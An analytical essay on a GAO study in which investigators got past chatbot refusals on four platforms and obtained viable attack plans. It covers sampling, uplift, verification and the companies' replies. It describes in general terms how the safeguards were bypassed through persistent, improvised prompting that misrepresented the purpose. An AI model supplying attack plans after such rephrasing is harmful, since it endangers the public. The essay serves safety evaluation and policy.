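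The companies also had chances to step in earlier. Their platforms repeatedly refused requests from the same user on the same dangerous subject, and a company could treat that pattern as a warning sign. But novelists, students and safety engineers also run into refusals and rephrase their questions, so stricter rules would catch more of them too. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives the example of Anthropic's Fable 5 (CNAS, 2026). Anthropic released the model with deliberately cautious safeguards, knowing that they would sometimes block harmless requests and frustrate users.

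### Two counts of the answers

OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy expectations, according to Brinsa.

Kevin Walsh gave the other count, which covers more than 300 prompts that GAO sent to one company he did not name. The company's representatives told GAO that about a third had led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to redirections toward something less harmful, FedScoop reports. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said.

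GAO has not identified Walsh's company, and investigators could easily have sent a similar number of prompts to another platform. Neither source supports combining the figures, for example to say that ChatGPT refused a third of the prompts.

The two companies also measured different things. OpenAI compared each answer with its policy, while the company Walsh described sorted its answers into three types, none of which covers harmful answers. If the total was 300, there were about 100 of each type. GAO still got a viable plan from that platform, so the answers that made up the plan must have been too few to change the roughly equal split, or the company must have counted them as benign answers or redirections.

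OpenAI made its count by grading its own product, and it had an obvious interest in a low number. It also applied its current policy, which may differ from the one in force when GAO ran the tests. Someone applying a stricter standard to the same 325 responses might well find more than three that fell short, but outsiders can't check because GAO has withheld the conversations.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

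Three answers in 325 is 0.9%, a small risk for a user who asks one question. For a persistent user, the calculation is the same as for GAO's 24-hour limit, with answers in place of hours. If every answer has the same 3-in-325 chance of falling short, the chance of at least one such answer among *n* answers is:

1 − (1 − 3/325)ⁿ

At OpenAI's present rate, a user's chance of getting at least one answer that falls short is about 17% in 20 answers, 50% in 75 and 95% in 325. Even if OpenAI cut that rate to a tenth, the chance in 325 answers would still be about one in four.

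The 0.9% comes from investigators who were trying to bypass ChatGPT's safeguards, so these percentages don't apply to its ordinary users. The rate among people asking about recipes or homework is presumably far lower. An answer that falls short of policy also isn't necessarily a viable plan. It might contain one forbidden detail or be objectionable for a reason that has little to do with the attack.

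Successive answers, like successive hours, are also not independent, because users adapt their prompts to earlier answers. In GAO's tests, the risk was probably very low while investigators used prewritten prompts and higher once they improvised.

In a hypothetical conversation of 325 answers, the first 200 carry no risk and each of the remaining 125 carries a 2.4% risk (3 in 125). The average risk per answer is still 0.9%, and the chance of at least one bad answer is still about 95%. But a user who gives up after 20 answers has no chance of getting one, compared with 17% if the risk were spread evenly. A user who already knows the approach that worked, and can skip the first 200 prompts, has a 38% chance within 20 answers. A company has more reason to worry about the second user, but an average rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

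Dependence between attempts can also help the company. A model may become more likely to refuse after several suspicious prompts, and the company can end the attempts by suspending the account. Further prompts would then add little or nothing to the user's chance of success. GAO's tests showed no sign that this happened soon enough on any of the four platforms.

### Single answers and whole conversations

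Both counts come from grading answers one at a time. Brinsa points out that almost all of ChatGPT's answers pass when graded this way, even though GAO found that the conversation as a whole produced a viable plan.

An answer that is harmless alone can be harmful in combination with others. For example, a chatbot does nothing wrong by repeating a tourist office's calendar of public events, but the same calendar could help someone plan an attack if the conversation has already covered explosives. A reviewer who sees only the calendar will reasonably mark it as acceptable.

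If the platforms mainly combined information that was already available, as GAO reports, a search for individual answers containing secret or forbidden facts may turn up very few. The harm builds up over the conversation, so a company has to examine the whole exchange to see it. Refusal rates can also miss this harm, because a platform could refuse 100 prompts and still give a user everything needed for a plan in a few dozen other answers.

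Filters that screen both sides of a conversation partly solve this problem, since a prompt can show why an innocent-looking answer matters. But longer text takes more computing power to check and contains more that might look suspicious by accident. A filter also still has to infer what the user wants from what the user chooses to write. Walsh similarly said, in an interview quoted by FedScoop, that working out the motive behind a question "is currently beyond this technology".

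A better measure for an auditor would be the share of whole conversations that end with usable information. All four of GAO's test conversations did, but four is far too few for a reliable rate. To get one, a company could have several testers hold many complete conversations and ask specialists to judge what each tester had learned by the end. This would take much more work than grading 325 answers separately.

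### Whether the safeguards "failed"

According to GAO's report, its prompts "triggered the platforms' safeguards", which the investigators then circumvented. GAO's Walsh was blunter in the interview, saying, "We got the nefarious information that we were after, so in this case ...".

News outlets chose between these descriptions. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) emphasizes the result, and its summary says the safeguards failed to prevent investigators from developing the plans. The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026) compares eleven outlets' stories and finds that they differed in which half of the sequence they put first. The site produces its comparisons by machine, so its reading of tone deserves some caution. The article also quotes Walsh as saying that the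 safeguards "failed" in "our single test of each of these companies".

The two descriptions are compatible. The report describes the sequence of events, in which the platforms reacted to the prompts and the investigators then found a way past the safeguards, while Walsh describes the outcome. Safeguards can respond as designed and still fail to stop a user, in which case it is fair to say they didn't work.

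GAO's evidence supports saying that the safeguards "failed" in each test, if the word means that the platforms reacted without preventing the plans. It would be false to say that the platforms never reacted, since all four refused. Four tests by persistent investigators also can't establish that the safeguards are useless in general, and the prewritten prompts that failed on every platform are evidence against that claim. Walsh limited his own statement with the words "in this case".

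Elsewhere in the interview, he went further and said the results are evidence that the products "are not fully in the control" of their companies. The word "fully" makes this a modest claim, because a single successful bypass is enough to show that control is incomplete, and GAO had one on each platform.

### Anthropic's statement on the industry's safeguards

GAO's report cites a June 2026 statement in which Anthropic said that every safeguard used in the industry can be bypassed, according to Lichtenberg. Anthropic made the statement after GAO's tests but months before the public knew of them, so it was not responding to the findings. Still, a company has an interest in describing its weaknesses as common to the industry, because that makes them look less like negligence.

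CNAS reached a similar conclusion that month and gave a technical reason. A model learns which requests to answer and which to refuse from examples in its training data. More and better examples bring its behavior closer to what the developer wants, but no model generalizes perfectly, so models will always answer some harmful requests. CNAS also argues that companies can strengthen their defenses enough to make successful attacks rare, citing Anthropic's results from January 2026.

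The statement GAO cites may be the one Anthropic published in June about a US government directive to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, writes that a bypass had prompted the directive. Anthropic described the bypass as potentially "narrow" and maintained that nobody had found a universal one for Mythos. A universal bypass works on almost any kind of forbidden request, while a narrow one works on only some. GAO tested only one scenario per platform, so its results can't show which kind its investigators found.

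Anthropic told GAO that it assumes any one safeguard can fail, so it layers its protections, FedScoop reports. All four companies said they have multiple layers of security, according to ABC News. If three layers each missed one harmful exchange in ten, and their misses were unrelated, only one harmful exchange in a thousand would get past all three.

The model and the filters are likely to have related misses because they screen much of the same text, so harmless-looking wording that gets a request past one may also get it past the other. Account review is a useful backup because it can draw on different evidence, such as a long series of refusals. But a company has to act on that evidence during the conversation, and in GAO's tests the only reported suspension came after the investigators had their plan.

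## What the platforms produced and how GAO checked it

### The four plans

Once the investigators had got past the refusals, they had one plan from each platform. In general terms, GAO's table of results describes the plans like this:

| | Platform A | Platform B | Platform C | Platform D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of attack | IED | IED | Drone attack on the grid | Firearms attack on the grid |
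| Specific location | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timing | Exact date and time | Exact date and time | None | A season |
| Enough information to plan and carry out an attack, in GAO's judgment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FedScoop reports that two platforms suggested attacking the grid with a drone, but GAO and Mascaro list one attack with a drone and one with firearms. The error doesn't affect the main finding, but it makes the two grid tests look more alike than they were.

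GAO writes in its summary that each platform gave detailed information "such as specific targets, locations, timing, and attack methods", but its table shows that Platform C gave no timing. The platform may have declined to suggest a date, the investigators may never have asked for one, or the stopping rule may have ended the test before timing came up.

Besides text, Platform B produced a timeline for preparing and carrying out the attack, Platform C produced an image of the attack, and Platform D produced a map. The timeline is probably the most useful to a beginner because it puts the steps in order. According to ABC News, GAO judged that at least one platform in the bombing scenario gave enough information to help someone produce "a very large IED".

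The table's last row has only yes and no answers, so it does not show how close any plan came to falling short. A plan that needed no changes would get the same yes as one that an attacker would have to correct in several places.

### What "viable" means

According to Brinsa, GAO calls information viable if someone "would likely be able to carry out plans" based on it. In Lichtenberg's quotation, the person "would likely be able to carry out the actions". The difference is slight, but someone may be able to carry out each action in a plan, such as buying an item or driving to an address, and still be unable to complete the plan. In both versions, GAO describes what a person could do, not what would happen as a result.

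Under GAO's definition, a plan can be workable and still fail because of outside conditions. Brinsa names traffic, weather and the police as things that could decide whether an attack succeeded.

The definition is vague about who "a person" is and what "likely" means. The person could have no training or years of experience with electrical equipment, and someone with experience might be able to follow a plan that an untrained person couldn't. "Likely" could mean a 55% chance or a 95% chance. This vagueness doesn't matter much for a descriptive study, but it would matter for estimating how many people could use such a plan.

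GAO does not always keep to its definition. Its web page for the report says the prompts produced "verified, feasible attacks that would cause harm", which predicts an outcome. Kevin Walsh also went beyond the definition in his interview when, according to FedScoop, he said experts had confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an impact. Even if a device's design is sound, a person might be unable to build it, or might be arrested on the way to the target.

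GAO found that a person could probably do what the plans described. This goes further than finding that the chatbots discussed attacks, but GAO did not find that the attacks would have worked.

### The checks

GAO worked with experts to decide which parts of the plans it could safely check, then checked them through research, surveillance and interviews. According to Brinsa, who gives the fullest account, investigators located and photographed materials the platforms had suggested, looked into whether buying them would trigger reporting requirements, and visited suggested locations.

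They also consulted two specialists. One was a bomb squad commander at a fire department in a "major metropolitan area", as ABC News quotes GAO. The other was a director at an association of electric companies who works on operational continuity (keeping a service running through a disruption).

Each check bears on a different part of GAO's finding.

| Check | Claim it can support | Question it leaves open |
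|---|---|---|
| Research | Individual facts in the plan are correct | Do the facts add up to a workable plan? |
| Visits and surveillance | The place exists and matches the platform's description | What would conditions be on the day? |
| Locating materials | A person could find them | Could that person use them correctly? |
| Reporting requirements | A purchase would, or would not, have to be reported | Would a seller become suspicious anyway? |
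| Bomb squad commander | The proposed device would work if someone built it properly | Could an untrained person build it? |
| Electric companies' specialist | The proposed damage would affect the power supply | How long would an outage last, and what would it cost? |

The research and the visits were worth doing because chatbots sometimes invent facts. A plan that depended on a closed building or a nonexistent event would be useless, and GAO would have had little reason to call it viable. But travel guides also provide correct addresses and dates, so these checks could more easily show that a plan was unworkable than that it was dangerous.

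Unlike the other checks, the one on reporting requirements tests a protection that has nothing to do with AI. If a seller has to report a purchase, the police may hear of a plot even when every safeguard on the platform has failed. Brinsa does not give the result. An attacker could use that result, but Congress could also use it to tighten the rules on sales as well as those on chatbots.

The finding that an attack would do damage depends almost entirely on the two experts' opinions, since photographs of materials and visits to a site can't show this. Both experts were good choices, because a bomb squad commander assesses homemade devices for a living and someone who plans for power disruptions should know what kind of damage causes them.

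Still, these are the judgments of two people, apparently one for each scenario. GAO could have asked a second bomb specialist to assess the same plans independently, to see whether the two agreed. People whose job is to prevent attacks may also be inclined to take a doubtful plan seriously, because dismissing a real threat is a much worse mistake than raising a false alarm. GAO could have checked for this by including a deliberately flawed plan to see whether the expert rejected it.

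GAO chose the grid scenario to represent economic harm. In FedScoop's paraphrase, the experts confirmed that an attack would cause "an impact", which could mean anything from a few minutes without power to days of closed businesses. To support a claim of economic harm of a particular size, GAO would need an estimate of how many customers would lose power, for how long, and what each hour would cost them.

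### What GAO did not check

GAO's investigators did not build a device or attack anything. Brinsa reports that GAO acknowledges it could not verify every step because of safety and time constraints. These limits affect how much the successful checks prove.

Places, dates and the availability of materials are fairly safe to verify, and a chatbot can often take them directly from public sources. Assembly instructions are much more dangerous to verify, and assembly is probably where a beginner would be most likely to fail. The details GAO could safely check were therefore not a random sample of each plan, and even if GAO found that most of them were right, the unchecked details could well be less accurate.

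The bomb squad commander's opinion fills part of this gap, since an expert can judge instructions without following them. But experts tend to underestimate how hard their work is for a newcomer. They may fill in details missing from a vague instruction without noticing, and then credit the platform with knowledge that was their own.

A government laboratory could have built a device from the instructions under controlled conditions. Engineers could have entered the damage proposed in the grid plans into the computer models that power companies use to prepare for outages. Either test would have shown more reliably than an interview whether the method worked. But it would not have shown that an ordinary person could carry out the plan, which is the criterion in GAO's definition, and the extra work would have created more dangerous material for GAO to protect.

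GAO's evidence is therefore strongest on whether the plans matched the real world, fairly good on whether the methods would work, and weakest on whether an untrained person could complete the practical steps.

### Errors in the plans

The checks revealed mistakes. Mascaro reports that in one case the roads were in the wrong places, and that in another the investigators found high walls that would make the targets difficult to see. Lichtenberg adds that the misplaced roads were on a map a chatbot had made, probably Platform D's, since that is the only map among the illustrations GAO lists.

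The mistake in the roads hardly matters, because anyone can compare a chatbot's map with an ordinary one. If the platform drew the map as a picture, the mistake is also weak evidence about the accuracy of its written instructions, because image generators can misplace a road even when the text beside the map gives the correct address.

The walls are a more serious problem because they could interfere with the attack itself. Mascaro does not say which plan they affected. Since GAO judged all four plans viable, it must have concluded either that an attacker could carry out that plan despite the walls or that the attacker could adapt it. If the plan needed adapting, the attacker would have to do part of the work, and the "yes" in GAO's table would apply to a corrected version of the plan rather than the one the platform wrote.

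How far errors weaken the finding depends on how many of them an attacker would catch. Suppose a plan has *n* steps, each step has a chance *e* of containing an error that would ruin the plan, and the attacker notices and corrects a share *c* of those errors. If the errors are independent, the chance that no serious error remains is:

(1 − e × (1 − c))ⁿ

In an invented example, a plan has 20 steps, each with a 5% chance of containing an error. An attacker who catches no errors has a 36% chance of ending up with a sound plan. Catching half the errors raises that to 60%, and catching 90% of them raises it to 90%. The same flawed plan could therefore be quite useful to a careful person even if it is nearly useless to a careless one.

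GAO's investigators found the walls by visiting the site, and an attacker who went there would see them too. A mistake in the instructions for a device would be harder to spot beforehand, and the attacker might discover it only when the device failed or went off too early. GAO was least able to check for errors of that kind. The two mistakes reported in the news coverage also can't be used to calculate an error rate without knowing how many details GAO checked.

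Brinsa writes that flawed plans "are not comforting", which is right about the roads and mostly right about the walls. It would be less convincing for an error that made a device fail, since a failed bomb is better than a working one. But companies can't rely on errors for protection, because they are trying to make their models more accurate for everyone, and improving the maps a model draws for tourists will also improve the ones it draws for attackers.

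### Old information, assembled quickly

As GAO acknowledges, the information in the plans "wasn't new". The platforms' contribution was to assemble it in hours instead of weeks or months.

The platforms selected facts for GAO's investigators, put them in order and made sure they fit together as a plan. Such a plan can be new even if every fact in it was already public, just as someone planning a two-week rail trip could find every train and hotel in public listings and still have to work out the itinerary. Doing this well takes some knowledge, because a person has to recognize which of thousands of available facts matter and what is still missing.

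Organizing information is also what people buy chatbots to do. GAO's letter to Hassan lists summarizing complex research and combining information from different internet sources among the ordinary uses of generative AI. FedScoop quotes Walsh making the same point about the platforms in his interview: "that assistance will help good guys, and it'll help bad guys". A company therefore can't solve the problem just by keeping secret or specialist material out of a model's training data. A model trained only on public sources could still put together a plan, unless its developer also made it worse at organizing information.

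The finding is less alarming in one respect because the information was public. A determined person could have found it without a chatbot, so the platforms did not make a new kind of attack possible. But they may have increased the number of people willing and able to do the work, and reduced the time it takes. Someone who would lose interest during a week of reading might keep going if it took only an afternoon. A shorter planning period also gives family, friends and the police less time to notice that something is wrong.

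All of this depends on how much time the platforms saved, and there is little evidence of that. The phrase "weeks or months" comes from the "Fast Facts" on GAO's web page, which gives no source for it. The report's one-page summary gives the 12-hour figure but no estimate of how long the work would take without AI. The letter to Hassan says in general terms that generative AI speeds up research, which is a reason to expect some saving, but GAO had no comparison group to measure it. The bomb squad commander might have been able to give a good estimate from experience.

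The comparison also seems to mix units, since the 12 hours are probably working hours, whereas "weeks or months" sounds like calendar time. Two weeks could mean 80 hours of full-time work, nearly seven times the platforms' upper limit of 12, or 14 hours of reading for an hour each evening. The platforms saved either most of the work or hardly any of it, depending on which GAO meant.

The two figures may also cover different tasks. A person who spends weeks planning an attack without AI would probably use some of that time to visit the place and find out where to get materials. GAO's investigators did those things after the chatbot conversations, so the 12 hours don't include that work. An attacker with Platform D's map would have needed to do some of the same checking before relying on it. A fair comparison would time both planners from the first question to a checked plan, and would probably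 show a smaller gap than the one between hours and months.

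## What four single tests can and cannot show

### Sample size

GAO got a viable plan in all four tests. However, Kevin Walsh cautioned that the testing does not represent "a statistically significant sample", Lichtenberg reports. Four tests are too few to estimate how often an attempt like GAO's would succeed.

A confidence interval shows how uncertain such an estimate would be. Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance of *n* successes in *n* attempts is then *p*ⁿ. The exact 95% interval leaves out any value of *p* so low that an unbroken run of successes would have had less than a 2.5% chance of happening. Its lower limit is the value at which *p*ⁿ equals 0.025:

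lower limit = 0.025^(1/n)

The upper limit is 100%, because attempts that always succeed would certainly produce such a run.

| Tests, all successful | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 4 | 39.8% to 100% |
| 10 | 69.2% to 100% |
| 36 | 90.3% to 100% |

GAO's four successes are compatible with a true success rate of about 40%, which would mean that most attempts fail. One test per platform gives almost no information about that platform's success rate. GAO would have needed 36 successes in a row to be reasonably sure that at least nine attempts in ten succeed.

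The 40% figure is also calculated as if the four platforms were equally easy to bypass, which they probably were not. If the success rates differ by platform, the chance of four successes is the four rates multiplied together. If three platforms could be bypassed every time and the fourth only once in 40 attempts, GAO's result would occur 2.5% of the time, which is just within the interval. The lower bound of 40% can therefore apply to the average success rate across the four platforms, but not to each platform individually.

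Even these wide intervals are valid only if GAO drew its attempts at random from all the attempts it wanted to describe. Its investigators instead tested two chosen scenarios during one spring, and they may have carried lessons from one platform to the next. The intervals account for chance, but not for differences between GAO's attempts and those people actually make, so the uncertainty about real attackers is larger than the table suggests, by an unknown amount.

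### Why one success is still proof

These limits don't weaken GAO's main finding. GAO set out to describe how people *can* misuse these platforms, so one success was enough. That success doesn't show how many people could do the same, and the only success rate it rules out completely is zero.

However, the proof depends on the success being real. In its letter, Anthropic accepts that a persistent tester can obtain harmful answers by lying about the reason for a request, and writes that "we take the finding seriously", but adds that it can't verify GAO's findings, according to Mascaro. More tests would not settle that objection, because Anthropic could have said the same if GAO had reported 40 plans instead of four.

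GAO can point to its checks with outside experts to address doubts about whether the plans were real. It also shared its findings with the companies on request. OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses, so it could examine at least some of the evidence itself. Anthropic's objection justifies wanting an independent look at the conversations, but it is weak evidence that the bypass never happened, particularly since the company accepts that such bypasses are possible.

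The other companies were only slightly more combative. FedScoop reports that the four companies' statements to GAO generally pointed to existing policies and procedures, and noted that models make mistakes or that the technology can't stop every harmful use. OpenAI said it welcomed the chance to respond to the findings "as well as the work that remains". SpaceXAI wrote that it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each model release, but objected to the type of account GAO had used.

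The companies and GAO therefore disagree mainly about how much the tests reveal about the products people use now and about how one product compares with another.

### The age of the products

A bypass that worked in May might no longer work in December. OpenAI told ABC News that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT", according to Lichtenberg. Google also wrote in its letter that GAO tested earlier models and that "we continue to improve our models". All four companies told GAO that they had taken steps since the spring to improve their models and safeguards.

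GAO accepts that companies will keep refining their safeguards, but concludes that "in its current state, this technology can potentially be dangerous". ABC News reports that Walsh repeated the point to reporters on the day of the release, after noting the companies' assurances that they were still working on the problem. But the tests took place in spring and GAO published its conclusion in November, so the conclusion relies on the assumption that improvements made since the tests have not fixed the weaknesses they found. That assumption is reasonable, given how long people have been finding ways around these safeguards, but GAO did not test it.

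The companies' replies have a similar weakness, because a company can truthfully say it improved its product without stopping the bypass GAO used. For example, it could add a filter that catches the exact wording but misses a paraphrase, or make the model refuse more often on average while a persistent user can still get through. None of the statements quoted in the press gives a before-and-after figure for the scenarios GAO tested.

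A new version can also increase the risk. If a company makes its model better at research and planning, a user who gets past the safeguards may receive a better plan. Whether the platform is safer overall then depends on which has changed more, the difficulty of bypassing the safeguards or the quality of the plan. A company can also replace its model without changing safeguards such as filters and account review.

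Repeating the tests is the obvious way to settle the matter, but no one appears to have published a repeat by early December 2026. Six days after the release, Brinsa used the heading "Promises are not reruns" to object to the companies' assurances.

The closest thing to later evidence is Tech Against Terrorism's test, which most of the AI systems failed. The press reported the results in October, after GAO's tests but before its report came out, in stories such as CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). McElroy (2026), in *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks*, reports that the questions drew "seriously dangerous responses". So the industry as a whole had probably not solved the problem by then. But the group used its own prompts and its own standard for failure on a much wider range of systems, so its overall figure can't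 show whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok had become harder to bypass since the spring.

Repeating a test properly would take more than resending the old prompts, because GAO's investigators improvised each prompt based on the answer before it. A newer version of the chatbot would give different answers, and the old prompts would soon stop making sense as replies. A refusal might then come from better safeguards or from a conversation that no longer made sense. The testers would have to start with the old prompts, then improvise under the same 24-hour limit with roughly the same skill as the first team.

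They would also need more than one attempt per platform. Suppose a platform that helped in the spring did not help in a single repeat. If the platform had not changed, one result of each kind would be equally likely to come in either order, so there would be an even chance of seeing apparent progress. If none of the four platforms helped in the repeat, the chance of all four showing that order by luck would be one in 16 (½ × ½ × ½ × ½). That would be encouraging but rather thin evidence about the four as a group.

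### Anthropic's objection to the comparison

According to FedScoop, Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can succeed but disputed the comparison between the models. A company can consistently agree that its product has a weakness and object to comparing its result with a competitor's.

The objection is valid against any ranking of the platforms, but GAO did not try to rank them. It does not weaken the finding that all four helped with attack planning. That finding combines four separate results, and each would hold even if GAO had tested only that platform.

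### The missing comparison group

GAO had no group of investigators who tried to make the same plans with web search alone. A larger sample would give a better estimate of how often people succeed with a chatbot, but it would not show how many of them would have succeeded without one.

Researchers call the difference uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other sources. One simple way to measure it is to count successes:

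uplift = (share who succeed with AI) − (share who succeed without AI)

GAO's tests give a rough idea of the share of persistent investigators who could produce a plan with a chatbot, but no information about the share who could do so without one. Even if the platforms behaved exactly as GAO describes, the uplift would be zero if everyone could have written an equally good plan with a search engine in the same time, and very large if nobody could have. GAO compares hours with "weeks or months", which is a claim about uplift in time, but it measured only the hours.

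A randomized trial in biology shows how much a comparison group can change the conclusions drawn from a test. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. Between June and August 2025, participants attempted practical laboratory tasks that together made up a longer procedure. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the procedure.

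Only 5.2% of the novices with AI and 6.6% of those with only the internet completed the procedure, or about four and five people respectively. The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 times. They concluded that the models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase the number of novices who could complete the procedure, though they may have helped a little.

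The largest gap came in a task that involved growing cells, which 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the people without AI completed. The AI therefore accounted for at most about 13.5 percentage points of the result, and chance could explain even that. If the researchers had tested only the AI group, they could truthfully have reported that more than two thirds of novices succeeded with the help of AI, which would sound like a strong effect. GAO's four successes are like that one-group result, because there is no result without AI to compare them with.

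The trial doesn't show that GAO's platforms gave no uplift. It tested older models on a different subject, and it measured hands-on work, whereas GAO's investigators only had to obtain a plan. A chatbot may help much more with choosing and ordering information than with handling equipment. If so, uplift would be greater at the planning stage, which GAO tested, than at the practical stage, which safety concerns kept GAO from testing. That is a plausible reading of both studies, but confirming it would require a trial of planning itself.

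GAO could have learned something from even a very small comparison group. Suppose it had taken eight investigators of similar ability, picked four at random to use chatbots, and limited the other four to search engines and libraries. Suppose also that all four with chatbots had produced a viable plan within the time limit and none of the others had. If the chatbots made no difference, the same four people would have succeeded either way. There are 70 ways to pick four people from eight, so the chance that GAO would have given chatbots to exactly those four is one in 70. If two or three of the search-only investigators had also succeeded, Congress would have learned that the platforms mattered less than the headlines implied.

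With such a group, GAO would have had up to four more plans to check and protect, and the searchers' knowledge of the subject would have affected the results considerably. GAO also didn't need the group to answer its own question. Uplift matters when someone uses the report to argue that chatbots have made attacks more likely, because that argument depends on the second share as well as the first.

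### What CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate measured

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate designed a test with nearly the opposite priorities to GAO's. Their researchers, posing as teenagers, collected 720 responses from ten platforms in November and December 2025, and the Center reported that eight of the ten typically helped.

GAO followed one conversation per platform until it produced a plan. CNN and the Center collected 72 responses per platform and counted how many of them helped, which allows a more precise estimate of each platform's rate. If a platform had helped in exactly half of its 72 responses, the 95% interval for its rate would run from about 38% to 62%. GAO's single conversation per platform gives an interval of 2.5% to 100%. The uncertainty in the 72-response results is somewhat larger than this calculation suggests, since answers within the same conversation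 tend to resemble each other, but the gap between the best and worst platforms is wide enough to remain clear.

The Center graded more responses than GAO did, but in less depth. It judged the answers only as text, whereas GAO checked its plans on site and with experts, and a response can help an attacker without amounting to a plan. The Center also campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, so it has an interest in a high failure rate, much as OpenAI has an interest in a low one when it grades its own product.

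The choice of persona also affects what a test measures. A company has an additional reason to be careful when a user appears to be 13, so helping that user is a particular kind of failure. GAO's personas were ordinary adults with subscriptions. A company that tightened its rules only for minors could pass a test with a 13-year-old persona and still fail GAO's.

Claude was one of the two platforms that usually refused to help CNN and the Center's testers, but GAO obtained a viable plan from it a few months later. Both results can be right, because Claude may refuse most people who ask for help with violence even if a persistent tester can eventually get it. A parent would probably care more about how often Claude refuses, and a counterterrorism officer about whether someone persistent can get help.

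The studies can be set out by the question each design answers.

| Study | Design | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | One long test on each of four platforms, with checks on the plans | Can a persistent user get a viable plan? | How often would this happen, and would web search do as well? |
| CNN and the Center | 720 responses from ten platforms | How often does each platform help a teenager who asks about violence? | Would the help add up to a workable plan? |
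| Tech Against Terrorism | Hundreds of prompts to more than 130 systems | How common are failures across the industry? | How much could a persistent user get from one system? |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, assigned at random to use AI or only the internet | Does AI help beginners complete the work? | Do the results apply to newer models or to planning an attack? |

More data of the kind in one row would not supply the evidence in another. With 7,200 responses instead of 720, the Center would have more precise percentages but still no evidence on uplift. GAO could have estimated its own success rate well by testing each platform 36 times, but it still would not know what a search engine could do.

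### Hassan's conclusion and the planned hearing

Senator Hassan drew a stronger conclusion than GAO did. "The AI public safety threat is no longer theoretical," she said in a statement on the day of the release. She also said that if Congress does not act, "it is a question of when — not if" someone will use AI to plan and carry out a major attack. Mascaro reports that Hassan's planned committee hearing on AI risks will take place after the new Congress takes over in January.

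Whether the threat is "no longer theoretical" depends on which threat she means. If she means that a member of the public could get a workable attack plan from a popular chatbot, GAO's tests support her. The small sample is no objection, because four tests are enough to show that the safeguards on these four platforms, in the versions GAO tested, would not stop every such attempt.

If she means that people will use such plans to carry out attacks, the tests offer little support, because GAO's investigators had no intention of hurting anyone. Hassan made this distinction when she said the same information could kill people if it reached a terrorist "who actually intends to carry out an attack", according to ABC News. Better evidence comes from criminal cases, such as those of the gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI in their planning. Those cases show that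 the misuse is real, but they leave open the uplift question of whether the gunmen would have been less dangerous without a chatbot.

"When, not if" is a forecast that holds for almost any risk over a long enough period. If the chance of a major AI-assisted attack is the same every year, the chance that at least one has happened grows over time, just as a tester's chance of success grows with repeated attempts. It reaches 50% after 69 years if the yearly chance is 1%, but after just over three years if the yearly chance is 20%. Congress would presumably respond differently to these two cases, but it can't use GAO's tests to tell which is closer to the truth, because the yearly chance depends on how many people want to carry out such an attack, how many of them would get past the safeguards and how many would then succeed in practice.

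The forecast may have sounded more certain than it was because the release came during a week of outages at banks, airlines and government agencies, and Lichtenberg covered both subjects in the same story. Nobody had blamed a terrorist for the outages, and the Director of National Intelligence called them separate problems connected with maintenance and technical changes. GAO's report doesn't address AI's role in finding software flaws. The outages may be a good reason for Congress to look at AI, but they don't add to GAO's evidence on attack planning.

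Hassan can argue for action without relying on the forecast. A very large harm can justify precautions even when its probability is uncertain, and a precise estimate could require waiting until attacks have happened. The limits of the tests matter more for deciding what Congress should do. If the companies have already closed the gaps, a law based on how the platforms behaved in spring 2026 would achieve little. If chatbots give attackers almost no uplift, tighter rules on dangerous materials might save more lives than tighter rules on chatbots. If the uplift is large, the case for binding requirements on the companies is much stronger.

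Her hearing could collect some of the missing evidence. Senators could ask each company whether it has tried GAO's scenario on its current product, how many full conversations it ran and how many ended with usable information. They could ask GAO to repeat the tests and give the committee the platforms' names in private, which would allow a comparison over time without telling attackers which chatbots to use. They could also ask for a comparison group to measure how much the chatbots add, since a second set of four successes would show only that the problem had persisted despite the companies' improvements.
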